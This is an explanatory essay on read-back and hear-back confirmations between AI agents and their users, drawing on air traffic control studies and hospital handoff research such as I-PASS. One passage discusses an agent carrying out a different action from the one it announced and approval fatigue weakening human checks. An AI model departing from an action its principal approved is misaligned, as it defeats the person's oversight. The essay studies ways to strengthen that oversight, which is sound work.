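# Closed-loop confirmation between AI agents and the people they act for

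## What is a closed-loop confirmation, and what can it catch?

In a closed-loop confirmation, the receiver of an instruction repeats it to the sender, who must confirm or correct the repetition before the exchange ends. Pilots do this with air traffic controllers, and hospital teams do it in emergencies. Designers of AI agents have adopted a similar step, in which the agent, before acting, states what it has understood or what it is about to do and waits for a person to agree.

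Here, an AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools on someone's behalf. It is built around a large language model, a program that produces text in response to text. The model can act only through other software, which reads its output and carries out any commands in it, such as running a search, making a payment or deleting a file. Each of these commands is called a tool call. Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, mention agents that schedule meetings, book flights, buy groceries and run computer code. An agent's principal is the person it acts for and whose instructions it should follow.

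*CHEQ* (Rosenberg, White and Jennings, 2025), a draft protocol for confirmations of this kind, gives an example of what can go wrong. A user and a travel-booking agent discuss at length whether the user should fly business class or coach. Finally the user says "go ahead and book it", meaning coach. The agent thinks they settled on business class, sends a tool call to the airline's system and buys a ticket the user cannot afford. There was no technical fault, since the user's words arrived intact and the airline received a valid order.

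### Message, read-back, hear-back

In a closed-loop confirmation, the sender gives a message, the receiver repeats its content (the read-back), and the sender listens to the read-back and corrects it if it is wrong (the hear-back). StatPearls, an online medical reference, gives much the same steps for hospital teams and traces them to military radio. ICAO's *Importance of ATC Readback and Hearback* (2025), a paper that Pakistan presented to the International Civil Aviation Organization, cites the international rule that flight crews must read back the safety-related parts of a clearance and controllers must listen for discrepancies. ANAC's *readback*, a glossary entry from Brazil's civil aviation agency, quotes the controller's duty to correct an error immediately.

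When a principal instructs an agent, the principal is the sender and the agent is the receiver. The agent therefore gives the read-back and the principal does the hear-back, so the principal has to notice anything the agent got wrong.

People use a looser version of this loop in ordinary conversation. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, call it grounding, the process by which a speaker and a listener reach a shared belief that the listener has understood. On their account, a contribution to a conversation consists of both the speaker's sentence and the listener's evidence of having understood it. Silence is poor evidence because a listener who has misunderstood may not know it, so speakers look for positive evidence, such as a nod, a relevant answer or a repetition.

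How much evidence of understanding people look for depends on what is at stake. In Clark and Brennan's phrase, understanding has to reach "a criterion sufficient for current purposes". An occasional "uh huh" is enough for a story about a neighbour, but a telephone number needs more. In British calls to directory enquiries that Clark and Brennan cite, customers repeated the number to the operator more than 70 percent of the time. Speakers also try to keep their joint effort as low as they can. A full read-back takes more effort, so people keep it for content that has to be exactly right.

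The two parties can also have different criteria for deciding that a message has been understood. Clark and Brennan imagine a father teaching his five-year-old son to work a machine. The son thinks he has understood, but the father still has serious doubts and keeps testing him. An agent that buys a ticket because a person said "go ahead and book it" is in the son's position, since it relies on its own judgment that it has understood.

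Their account also separates hearing from understanding. A listener can catch every word and still not know what the speaker meant. The booking agent heard the words correctly but misunderstood what "it" referred to, so an exact echo ("You said: go ahead and book it") would have been accurate but wouldn't have exposed the mistake.

Brennan (1998), in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, applied the theory of grounding to software, using a voice-controlled e-mail program as an example. The reply "I heard you say Read email messages" shows that the program received the words, while "Do you want me to Read email messages?" shows how it interpreted them while the user can still stop it. For risky commands, she recommends asking this question just before the risk arises. Brennan reserves the term "common ground" for people, who can be mutually aware of what they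 share. Bansal and colleagues also use it for agents, but only to mean that the agent's working assumptions match the user's.

### Five things the agent could write

A confirmation step is any point at which an agent pauses until its principal agrees. Examples include a permission prompt, which covers one action, and a plan approval, which covers a sequence of intended actions. Suppose an agent is arranging a trip from Newark to Madrid on 8 August and has wrongly settled on business class.

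| Form | What the agent might write | Would it expose the mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Read-back | "You want a business-class ticket from Newark to Madrid on 8 August. Is that right?" | Yes, before any money moves |
| Permission prompt | "Allow the booking tool to run? EWR–MAD, 8 Aug, cabin J, $3,900." | Yes, if the user balks at the price or knows that J means business class |
| Plan approval | "I will sign in to the airline, buy the business-class ticket, pay with your saved card and add the trip to your calendar. Go ahead?" | Yes, if the user reads all four steps with care |
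| Clarifying question | "Did you settle on business or coach?" | Yes, but the agent has to be in doubt to ask it |
| Report after the fact | "I have booked your business-class ticket to Madrid." | Yes, but only after the purchase |

Each of these works only because the text includes the cabin class or some recognisable trace of it, and such details are easy to leave out. In *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) illustrate explicit confirmation with a caller who asks to fly from Denver to New York on the morning of 21 September on United Airlines. The system asks the caller to confirm only the two cities and the date, so a "yes" doesn't confirm the time of day or the airline. In *Pilot-Controller Communication Errors*, an analysis of 386 incident reports, Cardosi, Falzarano and Han (1998) write that when an airport has more than one runway in use, a read-back without the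 runway number is little better than none. Similarly, a confirmation without the cabin class is of little use to someone who wants to fly coach.

The clarifying question has a real advantage. The user has to supply the answer, and nobody can reply to "business or coach?" with an automatic yes. Its weakness is that the agent must first register a doubt, and in the flight case it had none. Older speech systems handled doubt with a score. Jurafsky and Martin describe a scheme with three rising thresholds, α, β and γ, for the system's confidence in what it heard:

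- below α, the system rejects the utterance and says that it did not understand;
- from α up to β, it confirms explicitly ("Is that correct?");
- from β up to γ, it confirms in passing, as in "When do you want to travel to Shanghai?";
- from γ upwards, it does not confirm at all.

The confidence score usually measures how likely the transcription is to be correct. When a user types "go ahead and book it", there is nothing to mishear, so a system that asks for confirmation only when the score is low would make the booking without asking. An agent can read back a request even when it has no doubts about it. Brennan makes the same point about error messages: if a system gives feedback only when it detects a failure, users have little chance to spot problems it cannot detect.

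The report after the fact is not a confirmation step, because the agent does not pause. How useful it is depends on the airline's refund policy.

### Four kinds of error

In the case of the wrong cabin class, the principal gave a sound instruction and the agent misunderstood it. Closed-loop confirmation is meant for this kind of error and can in principle catch it, since the principal knows what they meant. Whether it succeeds depends on what the agent reads back. Bansal and colleagues describe an agent that mistakes a business trip for a holiday and books scenic flights with several layovers and a luxury resort far from the meeting. The principal could have caught the mistake only if the agent had read back the trip's purpose, because the destination and dates would have been correct.

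Sometimes the instruction itself is wrong. Suppose the user asks for 8 August, but the wedding is on the 7th. The agent correctly reads back "8 August". Cardosi and colleagues point out that a read-back lets controllers check both what they said and whether they meant to say it. The second check often fails. In what they call a "hearback type II" error, the pilot repeats the instruction accurately, and the controller does not notice that it was the wrong instruction. One controller gave a heading of 200 degrees when the right one was 050. Such errors made up 18 percent of the 407 in their sample, but the sample comes from voluntary reports, mostly of errors that nobody corrected in time, so it doesn't show how common they are.

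In principle, the loop can catch a slip of the tongue but not a false belief. A user who is mistakenly sure that the wedding is on the 8th will confirm that date every time. To catch the mistake, the agent would have to check the date against something outside the exchange, such as the invitation in the user's inbox, which goes beyond reading back.

A different problem arises when the agent does something other than what it announced. The agent writes "coach", the user agrees, and the tool call orders business class. This can happen without deceit. Bansal and colleagues describe a shopping agent whose plan looks fine until it runs into items that are out of stock. Similarly, the last coach seat might sell between the user's "yes" and the purchase, and the agent might take the next seat it finds. The loop cannot catch this kind of error because it closed before the error happened, when the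 user confirmed a correct read-back.

Four terms help describe the gap between what an agent says and what it does. An agent's stated intention is what it says it will do, whether in a plan, a prompt or its visible reasoning. Faithfulness is the degree to which the agent's account matches what it does and why. The action log is a record of what the agent did, kept by the surrounding software rather than the agent, so it can be used to check the agent's account. Binding is a technical guarantee that the action carried out is exactly the one the person approved, so it prevents departures that a log would reveal only afterwards.

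A confirmation can catch an effect that nobody foresaw if it states that effect. Brennan describes a user, Don, who types a command to copy a report to "public" and then another to copy a budget there. He believes that "public" is a folder, but no such folder exists, so the computer writes the report into a file named "public" and then overwrites it with the budget. A read-back of either command would have matched what Don typed and what he meant to type. The message "Overwrite file: public?" would have alerted him to the problem because it states what the second command would do.

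The loop can catch an unexpected effect only if a person or program predicts it and states it beforehand. Overwriting a file is easy to predict, but Brennan warns that such safeguards typically cover only the errors their designers thought of in advance. Bansal and colleagues give the example of an agent that books a flight and also signs the user up for a credit card to get a better deal. If the card was part of the agent's plan, a fuller announcement would have shown it. But if the application then hurts the user's chances of getting a mortgage, and neither the user nor the agent had thought of that, no read-back could have included it.

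### Comparing and judging

When a doctor calls out a dose and a nurse repeats it, the doctor knows the right answer, having chosen it a moment earlier. The hear-back is a comparison between what the doctor hears and what the doctor has in mind. Controllers even have the answer in writing. The ICAO paper includes a checklist for the organisations that provide air traffic control, and whoever fills it in has to observe whether controllers check each read-back against their notes on the flight strip, the slip that records an aircraft's clearances. (How much the practice helps patients is another matter, and StatPearls finds little empirical evidence for it in healthcare.)

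The cabin class works the same way, since the user knows the answer is coach, but many of an agent's requests do not. Suppose someone tells a coding agent to fix a failing test, and the agent asks permission to run a command that deletes a folder and reinstalls four software packages. The person never mentioned a folder or any packages, so they can't check the command against their original message. They have to judge whether the folder is disposable and whether the new packages will break something else, and people often hand over a task precisely because they don't know such things. Bansal and colleagues list ways an agent's repair of a program can go wrong: it may open a security hole, remove an unrelated function, or be so convoluted that it takes a long time to review. A person would not find any of these problems by comparing the repair with the words "fix the bug".

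A single request can call for both comparison and judgement. In the permission prompt for the Madrid flight, the user can compare the cabin class with what they wanted, but has to judge whether $3,900 is a fair price for it. Good wording can also turn a judgement into a comparison. Don could answer "Overwrite file: public?" without knowing how the copy command works, because he knew he had not meant to overwrite anything. However, the principal then relies on the description being true.

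Comparing and judging also fail differently. A comparison fails when the person isn't paying attention. Cardosi and colleagues note that controllers hear a correct read-back more than 99 percent of the time, and so they miss the rare wrong one. A judgement can fail even when the person is paying full attention. A rubber stamp is an approval given without a check that could have led to a refusal. This includes the user who clicks "yes" without looking and the user who reads every character of a command, does not understand it and approves it anyway. Consent fatigue, or approval fatigue, is the decline in attention as requests pile up. Sending fewer requests may help with fatigue, but it will not help a user understand what a command does.

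Two measures help tell a careful reviewer from one who approves requests without checking them. The approval rate is the share of all requests that the reviewer approves. The catch rate is the share of wrong or dangerous requests that the reviewer refuses. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests, of which 5 are dangerous. One reviewer refuses exactly those 5. Another refuses 5 harmless requests and approves the dangerous ones. Both have an approval rate of 95 percent, but the catch rate is 100 percent for the first and zero for the second.

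## Does read-back reduce errors in hospitals and in the air?

Read-back reveals errors that would otherwise go unnoticed, and people then correct many of them. The hospital studies supporting this are small, and they count incorrect messages rather than harm to patients. Aviation researchers have had more data because control centres record their radio traffic. The recordings show how often pilots repeat instructions incorrectly and how often controllers fail to correct them.

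### Laboratory calls and bedside orders

Hospital laboratories telephone urgent results to the people treating the patient. In *Improving patient safety by repeating (read-back) telephone reports of critical information*, Barenfanger, Sautter and colleagues (2004) tested a rule requiring anyone who took such a call at three healthcare organisations to repeat the message. Over 822 calls, the repetitions revealed 29 errors (3.5 percent), which the callers corrected.

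Asking for the repetition and listening to it took 12.8 seconds per call on average. For 822 calls that comes to about 2.9 hours, or six minutes of telephone time for each error corrected. Two people are on the line, so the working time is nearer twelve minutes. Whether that time is well spent depends on the error. *Improving the Safety of Telephone or Verbal Orders* (Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory, 2006) describes a nurse who heard a blood sugar of 157 as 257 and gave the patient six units of insulin instead of two. Many of the 29 errors may have been less serious, since Barenfanger and colleagues counted wrong messages and did not follow the patients.

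The study had no comparison group, but it hardly needed one here, because each error showed up in the receiver's own words, making it fairly clear what the receiver would have believed without the read-back. Some of the errors might have come to light later anyway, for instance when a doctor opened the written result. The study can't show what share of wrong repetitions callers caught, because any they missed are presumably not among the 29 errors. Calls to physicians had the highest error rate, but that rests on 6 errors in 95 calls and doesn't show that doctors listen worse than nurses.

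Cincinnati Children's Hospital tried read-back on bedside rounds, where a senior doctor says an order aloud and a resident, a doctor in training, types it into the computer. According to MDedge's *Readback System Eliminates Errors At Ohio Hospital*, a senior doctor checked every order from five consecutive days without the residents' knowledge and found errors in 7 of 77. Michael Vossmeyer, the paediatrician who led the study, then had residents read the orders back before the team left the room, and the senior doctor signed them only if they were correct. Another five days of hidden checks found no errors in 75 orders. Read-back added less than 90 seconds to each visit.

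Accounts of the study disagree about its size. The Cincinnati Children's press release, *Verbal Medical Order Errors Reduced to Zero*, gives 70 orders and an error rate of 9.1 percent. These cannot both be right, because 9.1 percent of 70 is 6.4 orders. *To prevent ordering errors, one hospital is bringing “read backs” to the bedside* (the magazine Today's Hospitalist, 2006) gives 70 patients instead of 70 orders. MDedge's figures of seven errors in 77 orders are probably correct, because they do give a rate of 9.1 percent.

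Chance is a poor explanation for the drop. If read-back had made no difference and the seven errors had been randomly distributed among the 152 orders, all seven would have been in the first batch less than 1 percent of the time. But the absence of errors in the second batch doesn't show that read-back eliminates them. Even with a true error rate of 4 percent, all 75 orders would be error-free about one time in twenty.

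The before-and-after design is a bigger problem, because the second five days may have had more careful residents or simpler cases. Residents who knew they would have to read their orders aloud may also have typed more carefully, in which case read-back prevented errors rather than catching them. Vossmeyer told Today's Hospitalist that he had wanted a "quick-and-dirty" project. Most of the seven errors were doses that would not have affected safety, but in two cases the resident had entered the wrong drug.

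In the Cincinnati routine, the residents read back what they had typed, so the check covered typing slips as well as mishearing. A purely spoken check would miss the error if a nurse correctly repeated "15 milligrams" from memory and then wrote 50. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, also asks the receiver to write the order down or enter it into a computer, read it back and wait for confirmation.

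### Does repeating a message help the person who repeats it?

Read-back might help the receiver remember a message even when there is no error to catch. Researchers looked for this effect in 88 simulated medical crises. They gave nurses and anaesthetic assistants facts about a patient, then staged an emergency in which the team had to call in an anaesthetist who knew nothing about the case. They used video recordings to note each time a team member mentioned one of the facts and how the anaesthetist responded. Anaesthetists were 8.27 times as likely to know a fact they had read back as one they had not replied to, and 3.16 times as likely to know one to which they had given any other spoken reply, such as "okay".

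This is an association, because nobody randomly assigned the anaesthetists to read information back. An anaesthetist who is listening closely is more likely both to repeat a fact and to remember it, even if repeating it adds nothing. The same is true of facts that are obviously important, or that a nurse says clearly or in a quiet moment. The gap between 8.27 and 3.16 is some evidence that repetition does more than signal attention, since any reply shows that the anaesthetist noticed someone speaking. But repeating a fact takes closer listening than saying "okay", so attention could still explain the gap. An experiment that randomly assigned the type of reply would separate the two explanations.

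If repeating an instruction does help with remembering or thinking about its content, the benefit goes to whoever repeats it. When an AI agent reads back an instruction, the agent does the repeating, so the person who has to approve the read-back doesn't get that help.

### How often people close the loop

Compliance with read-back depends heavily on the setting. CAP Today's *Study findings in brief* (2008) summarises an audit of 3,545 urgent laboratory results at 121 institutions, in which 96 percent of the telephone calls included a read-back. About half of the laboratories gave their callers a script.

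Emergency room teams do worse. *Completeness and Audibility of Verbal Orders for Medications and Blood Products* (Ryan, Williams and colleagues, 2025) covers 186 spoken orders given while teams at an American trauma centre treated badly injured patients. A medical student recorded the orders while standing within five feet of the doctor in charge. Someone repeated the order aloud for 73.5 percent of medication orders (111 of 151) and 61.9 percent of blood orders (13 of 21). The paper also cites an earlier study from a children's hospital in which teams closed the loop for only 26 percent of orders. The trauma centre treats up to four patients at once in a space divided by curtains, whereas a telephone call has two parties and usually one subject. The student could not make out about a fifth of the medication orders.

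These percentages overstate how often the loop closed, because Ryan and colleagues counted a loop as closed when someone repeated the order audibly, whether or not the doctor then listened.

Many of the orders were also incomplete. Only 14.1 percent of the medication orders gave the drug's name, dose and route (into a vein or some other way). Leaving out the route is often harmless because teams assume a vein, and 57.7 percent of the orders were complete if the route isn't required. The blood orders are more worrying. None of the 21 gave both the product and the blood type, and 11 gave neither, as in "Hang a unit of blood." A nurse could repeat that order perfectly and still fetch the wrong blood. A similar mistake prompted the study. After an incomplete order, a young woman with O-negative blood was given O-positive, which can endanger later pregnancies.

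Hospital staff seem to believe that read-back works, so doubt is probably not what limits its use. Prabhakar, Cooper and colleagues (2012), in *Introducing standardized “readbacks” to improve patient safety in surgery*, surveyed surgical and anaesthesia staff at a Denver hospital. Of the 92 who answered, 84 percent agreed that read-back would significantly reduce communication errors, but 62 percent named lack of time as a significant barrier. Sixty-five percent thought that the surgical staff already used read-back appropriately, although the hospital then used it only for critical test results. About half of the staff invited did not reply, and those who did may have been keener on read-back.

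People also forget added steps. Vossmeyer told Today's Hospitalist that even in the best circumstances people remember one only 85 to 90 percent of the time, and he hoped to build reminders into the hospital's computers. Software that runs an AI agent can go further and ensure the read-back by blocking an action until the agent has asked. The hear-back still depends on a person paying attention, and the best measurements of that come from air traffic control.

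### What controllers miss

In the laboratory study, only the people making the calls listened for errors. In the aviation studies, former controllers and pilots used recordings to compare each instruction with the pilot's reply, so they could count the errors the controller missed as well as those the controller caught.

*An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1993) used tapes from the centres that handle aircraft between airports. *An Analysis of TRACON (Terminal Radar Approach Control) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, Brett and Han, 1996) used tapes from approach control, which handles the crowded airspace around airports. *The Outcome of ATC Message Complexity on Pilot Readback Performance* (Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix, 2006) also examined approach control, but with a stricter definition of an error.

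| Airspace and year of report | Hours of recordings | Messages examined | Errors in read-backs | Errors left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| En route, 1993 | 47 | 3,576 | 27 | 3 (11%) |
| Approach control, 1996 | 48 | 9,409 | 81 | 32 (40%) |
| Approach control, 2006 | 52 | 11,159 | 723 | 665 (92%) |

None of these studies compares flying with read-back to flying without it, but the 1996 recordings allow a rough estimate of what read-back contributes. In 48 hours, controllers corrected 49 errors, about one an hour, that they would not have heard if the pilots had replied only "roger". Some of those pilots had probably understood the instruction but misspoken.

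Controllers caught 89 percent of read-back errors en route and 60 percent on approach. Pace may explain the difference. Approach controllers made about 270 transmissions an hour, against about 110 for en route controllers, and Cardosi notes that in busy periods a controller's attention may already be on the next instruction while the pilot is reading back the last one. Rarity doesn't explain the difference, since errors occurred in under 1 percent of messages in both settings. But the mix of errors also differed, and en route controllers missed only three errors, which is too few for a reliable comparison.

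Controllers miss some kinds of read-back error more often than others. On approach, they missed 3 of 14 wrong altitudes and 5 of 21 wrong radio frequencies, but 5 of 10 wrong speeds and 16 of 29 wrong headings (the compass direction to fly). Cardosi and colleagues suggest that controllers assign the same few altitudes and frequencies all day, so a wrong one stands out. In one case a controller told a pilot to fly heading 310 and slow to 210 knots. The pilot read back both numbers but swapped them, answering "three ten on the speed, two ten on the heading", and the controller did not correct the error.

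Cardosi attributes such lapses to expectation: "We are all set up to hear what we expect to hear." She concludes that telling pilots and controllers to "pay attention" will not reduce errors. She also describes how read-back can make people careless. Some pilots who are unsure of an instruction read back their best guess and count on the controller to object if it is wrong, and she advises them to ask instead.

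The 92 percent in the 2006 study reflects strict scoring, not inattention. Prinzo and colleagues scored read-backs against the official phraseology, so a pilot who answered "seventy knots" to "one seven zero knots" had made an error. Nearly two-thirds of the 723 errors were omissions of this sort, and controllers corrected fewer than 2 percent of them. A jet on approach cannot fly at 70 knots, and both pilot and controller know it. Researchers who sit beside controllers commonly hear them whisper "close enough". More lenient scoring reduces the share of read-backs with an error from about 6 percent to 1.3 percent.

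Pilots substituted one number for another 128 times, and controllers corrected only 38 of these errors (30 percent). Some of the other 90 may have been harmless in context. The recordings don't show whether a controller missed an error or noticed it and decided to let it go. Similarly, when someone approves a flawed request from an AI agent, the approval doesn't show whether they noticed the flaw.

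The closest precedent for an inattentive approver is the missed hear-back, in which a controller fails to notice that a pilot has read an instruction back incorrectly. Controllers are trained and only have to check the reply against what they said a few seconds earlier, yet they still miss a substantial share of wrong read-backs. A person approving an agent's requests between other tasks has no such training. However, an agent can wait for an answer, while an aircraft keeps moving and the controller has to attend to the next one.

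Controllers can also catch a missed error by watching the aircraft on radar, which is one reason most missed errors end harmlessly. Chen, Kopald and colleagues (2017), in *Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition*, estimate that American airport towers have one runway incursion, an aircraft on a runway without permission, for every 163,000 missed hear-backs. They assume one wrong read-back per hour on each of two radio frequencies at about 500 towers, with controllers missing 40 percent, and compare the total with 129 incursions over six years. This calculation treats every tower as busy around the clock, so the true risk per missed error is probably higher. It also leaves out every other kind of accident. Even so, the estimate suggests that a missed hear-back very rarely puts an aircraft on the wrong runway. An agent's principal may have nothing like radar, and watching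 would not help if the action is a payment or a deletion.

### Conditions for success

Short messages are easier to repeat correctly. In the 2006 recordings, pilots made errors in 3.8 percent of read-backs when the message covered one topic, such as speed, and in 25.7 percent when it covered four. *The Outcome of ATC Message Length and Complexity on En Route Pilot Readback Performance* (Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix, 2009) recommends that controllers put no more than three topics in a transmission. These figures mostly reflect the limits of a pilot's memory, which do not apply to software in the same way. But a long read-back is also harder to check. In one exchange on the 1993 tapes, a pilot got both the speed and the air-pressure setting wrong. The controller corrected the pressure setting, which came last, but missed the speed, which was off by 100 knots.

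Read-back also works only if the sender knows the right answer, as the laboratory callers and the senior doctors on rounds usually did. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory describes a doctor who ordered the antibiotic Zosyn by voice for a patient with a recorded penicillin allergy. Neither the doctor nor the nurse knew that Zosyn is a form of penicillin. The patient received two doses before the pharmacy noticed the next day, but was not harmed. Read-back cannot correct this kind of false belief, which is one reason to have a second person double-check.

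Read-back probably works better when errors are common enough to keep people listening. Laboratory callers met an error about once every 28 calls, and in Cincinnati about one order in 11 was wrong before read-back began. Approach controllers in 1996 heard an error in about one of every 116 messages. This condition is the least certain, because neither hospital study gives a catch rate, and en route controllers caught nearly all of their errors even though these were as rare as the approach controllers'. Frequency alone is also not enough, because the 2006 controllers heard errors constantly but most were trivial, and a listener used to letting trivial errors go may let a serious one go too.

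Finally, the receiver has to state the content of the message. A nurse who has heard 15 milligrams as 50 will say "yes" in good faith when the doctor asks whether the order was clear, so the doctor can catch the mistake only if the nurse says the number. For the same reason, Cardosi objects to pilots who answer an instruction with "roger", which gives the controller nothing to check. An AI agent meets this condition when it states the dose, the date or the cabin class. Unless the agent asks something like "business or coach?", the person usually only has to click, which is as uninformative as "roger".

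## Do structured handoffs and double checks prevent harm?

Structured handoffs probably prevent some errors, but the evidence that they prevent injuries comes mainly from one before-and-after study, and a later randomised trial found no effect. Mandatory double checks of medicines seem to achieve little the way nurses usually do them. In most of these studies staff followed the procedure, so the results help show whether following a confirmation procedure is enough to prevent harm.

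In a handoff, one clinician passes responsibility for a patient to another, usually at a change of shift. Researchers counted wrong messages in the studies of laboratory calls and bedside orders, but several handoff researchers have also counted injuries.

### The five parts of I-PASS

I-PASS is a widely used script for handoffs. AHRQ's *Tool*, a guide from the American government's health research agency, describes its five parts. Suppose a doctor going off duty hands over a four-year-old girl with pneumonia:

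- Illness severity: the doctor classes the patient as stable, unstable or a "watcher". Williams, Chien and Ribeira, who adapted I-PASS for emergency departments, define a watcher as a patient who any clinician feels may be at risk of getting worse. The girl is a watcher because her oxygen level has dipped twice.
- Patient summary: the doctor explains why she came in, how the staff have treated her and how she is now.
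- Action list: the doctor lists the remaining tasks, with a time and a responsible person for each, such as a blood test at ten o'clock.
- Situation awareness and contingency planning: the doctor says what might go wrong and what to do about it. If her oxygen level drops again, the night doctor should call intensive care.
- Synthesis by receiver: the night doctor summarises what she has heard, asks questions and restates the main tasks.

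The synthesis is a read-back in the receiver's own words. A pilot can repeat "heading 310" without knowing the reason for it, but a summary requires some understanding. If the night doctor says, "So she's on the mend and just needs a blood test," her colleague learns that the night doctor did not understand the warning, even if she heard every word. But a summary is harder to check than an exact repetition, because it always leaves something out and the sender has to decide whether each omission is a mistake.

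### The study that made I-PASS famous

Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, introduced the I-PASS handoff programme to trainee doctors on children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. At each hospital they counted errors for six months, spent six months introducing the programme, and then counted errors again over the same six months of the following year. Nurses searched the records of 10,740 admissions for possible errors. Two doctors then classified each incident without knowing which period it came from.

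Medical errors, meaning preventable failures in care, fell by 23 percent, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable adverse events, the errors that injured a patient, fell by 30 percent, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100. Handoffs still took about two and a half minutes per patient.

Two findings suggest that the handoffs caused some of the drop in preventable injuries. Receivers gave read-backs significantly more often at all nine hospitals, and the rate of unpreventable injuries stayed about the same (3.0 and 2.8 per 100 admissions). If the nurses had just become less thorough in looking for injuries, that rate should have fallen too.

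Other details are less reassuring. The nurses who searched the records knew whether the programme had started. Errors in taking a patient's history or examining the patient fell from 43 to zero, but better handoffs seem unlikely to have eliminated them. A change in how people recorded or classified errors might explain part of that drop. Medication errors, about half of the total at the start, barely changed.

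The benefit also varied by hospital. One hospital with less than a tenth of the admissions accounted for about 40 percent of the drop in the number of errors. Without that hospital, the error rate fell by about 17 percent instead of 23. Three hospitals had no significant reduction, even though their handoffs had also improved. At one of them, the rate rose from 22.1 to 26.0 errors per 100 admissions, which could be chance.

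### Better handoffs, same number of injuries

In *Handoff improvement and adverse event reduction programme implementation in paediatric intensive care*, Jorro Baron, Suarez Anzorena and colleagues (2021) tested a Spanish version of I-PASS in six children's intensive care units in Argentina. They used a stepped-wedge design, in which all units start without the programme and switch to it one after another in random order, so researchers can compare units that have switched with units still waiting. This guards against a weakness of the North American study, in which other improvements during the same months could have looked like an effect of I-PASS.

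Staff followed the script much better after the switch. They had previously complied with most items less than half of the time, but compliance with some items rose above 90 percent. The rate of preventable adverse events was 60.4 per 1,000 patient-days in both periods, or about one for every 17 days a child spent in intensive care. Staff did not think communication had improved either.

The trial doesn't rule out a modest benefit. Its 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data, runs from a 26 percent reduction to a 34 percent increase. The 30 percent reduction in the North American study lies just outside it. Jorro Baron and colleagues had planned for a much larger effect, a fall in the rate of preventable adverse events from 12 percent to 4.5 percent. Some units also had the programme for only four months. However, the people reviewing the records worked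 in the same units and knew when the programme had started. Any resulting bias would more likely have favoured I-PASS.

The journal that published the trial also ran an editorial that defends I-PASS and calls the evidence for it "overwhelming". The editorial argues that intensive care units are already so careful that a handoff script has less to improve, and that staff in the waiting units may have improved their handoffs because they knew about the trial. It also questions whether randomised trials are a good way to study a change in how people work, since leadership, local history and many other safety projects affect the result.

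That is too strong. The point about intensive care is reasonable, and a better handoff may well do more good on an ordinary ward. But compliance in the waiting units was so low that they cannot have improved their handoffs very much. And if other safety projects can hide the effect of I-PASS in a randomised trial, they can also create an apparent effect in a study without a comparison group. The editorial acknowledges that studies of I-PASS by people other than its developers have struggled to show better outcomes for patients. Its case for using I-PASS anyway is more convincing, because the script is cheap, staff can learn it quickly and nobody has found that it does much harm.

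### Three smaller studies

Tam, Nijjar and colleagues (2018), in *Structured patient handoff on an internal medicine ward*, randomly assigned 18 medical teams at a Vancouver hospital to training in a different handoff script or to usual practice. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, adapted I-PASS for surgeons at two American trauma centres. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of a PEWS-integrated electronic SBAR handover model for pediatric inpatients*, introduced an electronic form on three children's wards in Jingzhou, China. The form follows the SBAR script (situation, background, assessment and recommendation).

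| Study | What happened to handoffs | What happened to patients |
|---|---|---|
| Tam and colleagues | 62.9 patients handed over per 1,000 patient-nights with training, 46.9 without | Medical errors affected 4.8% of those handed over with training, 4.1% without |
| Stenquist and colleagues | 8 of 9 written elements improved | No significant change in readmissions, infections, blood clots or delirium |
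| Huang and colleagues | Error rate fell from 17.97% to 6.84% | Nursing adverse events, such as falls, fell from 11.17% to 4.72% |

The Vancouver result is weak evidence about safety because it rests on 20 errors in total. Tam and colleagues also looked for errors only among patients whom the day team had handed over, and the training changed which patients those were. The orthopaedic study covered 1,984 patients, but its outcomes were crude, since patients can return to hospital within 90 days for many reasons unrelated to a handoff. Stenquist and colleagues acknowledge that they may have had too few patients to detect a benefit. They also scored only the written handoffs, so their results don't show whether receivers gave a synthesis.

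The Chinese study has the most encouraging numbers but a weak design. Huang and colleagues compared January through March with June through August, and children's illnesses differ between winter and summer. All 47 nurses took part in both periods and had extra training in between. The researchers also based their checklist for counting errors on the template for the new form, so a nurse who read through the form would naturally score well.

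The nurses used SBAR on paper before the change, so the study doesn't compare structured handoffs with unstructured ones. Under the new process, software filled in much of the form from the hospital's records, and the form included a score for spotting children who were getting worse. The outgoing nurse corrected the form, and the incoming nurse confirmed and signed it at the bedside. The new process may well have reduced omissions, and it cut the time at each bedside from about six minutes to four. But a prefilled form is also easier to sign without checking, and Huang and colleagues warn hospitals to ensure that nurses verify the information instead of just accepting it.

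### Why might better handoffs not help patients?

One possible explanation for the mixed results is that I-PASS was only part of what the North American hospitals introduced. Trainees also had a two-hour workshop, an hour of role-play and a computer module, and senior doctors watched their handoffs and gave feedback. Any of this could have improved their communication throughout the day. The contrast with the orthopaedic study fits this explanation, since Stenquist and colleagues introduced their template largely by e-mail. However, the Argentine units had similar training and still saw no benefit. Because the training and the script were introduced together, none of these studies can show what the synthesis contributes by itself.

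The size of the original effect is another reason for caution. Tam and colleagues cite earlier work that linked poor handoffs to 20 to 24 percent of medical errors. If that is right, a 23 percent reduction would mean the programme eliminated nearly all errors that handoffs cause. More likely, the training also helped in other ways, handoffs cause more errors than reviewers recognise, or some of the drop had nothing to do with the programme.

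Low statistical power (too little data to detect a real effect) is a good explanation for the results in Vancouver and in orthopaedics. It is a weaker explanation for the result in Argentina, where the trial had enough data to show that a reduction as large as 30 percent was unlikely.

Finally, staff may comply without paying attention. Researchers usually score a handoff by checking whether each element is present. Stenquist and colleagues note that their method could not measure whether the information was accurate. Such a score also doesn't show whether the receiver took the information in. For example, a night doctor who recites the action list while thinking about another patient still gets full marks for synthesis.

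*I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* (Kapuria, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of a written I-PASS tool at a hospital in Atlanta. Doctors used the tool only 45 percent of the time during the trial and dropped it afterwards, even though 79 percent of those who answered a survey were satisfied with shift handoffs. In interviews, some said they had filled in the form while suspecting that the night staff never read it. One called it "just another thing to check off". Several preferred the hospital's chat system because it closed the loop.

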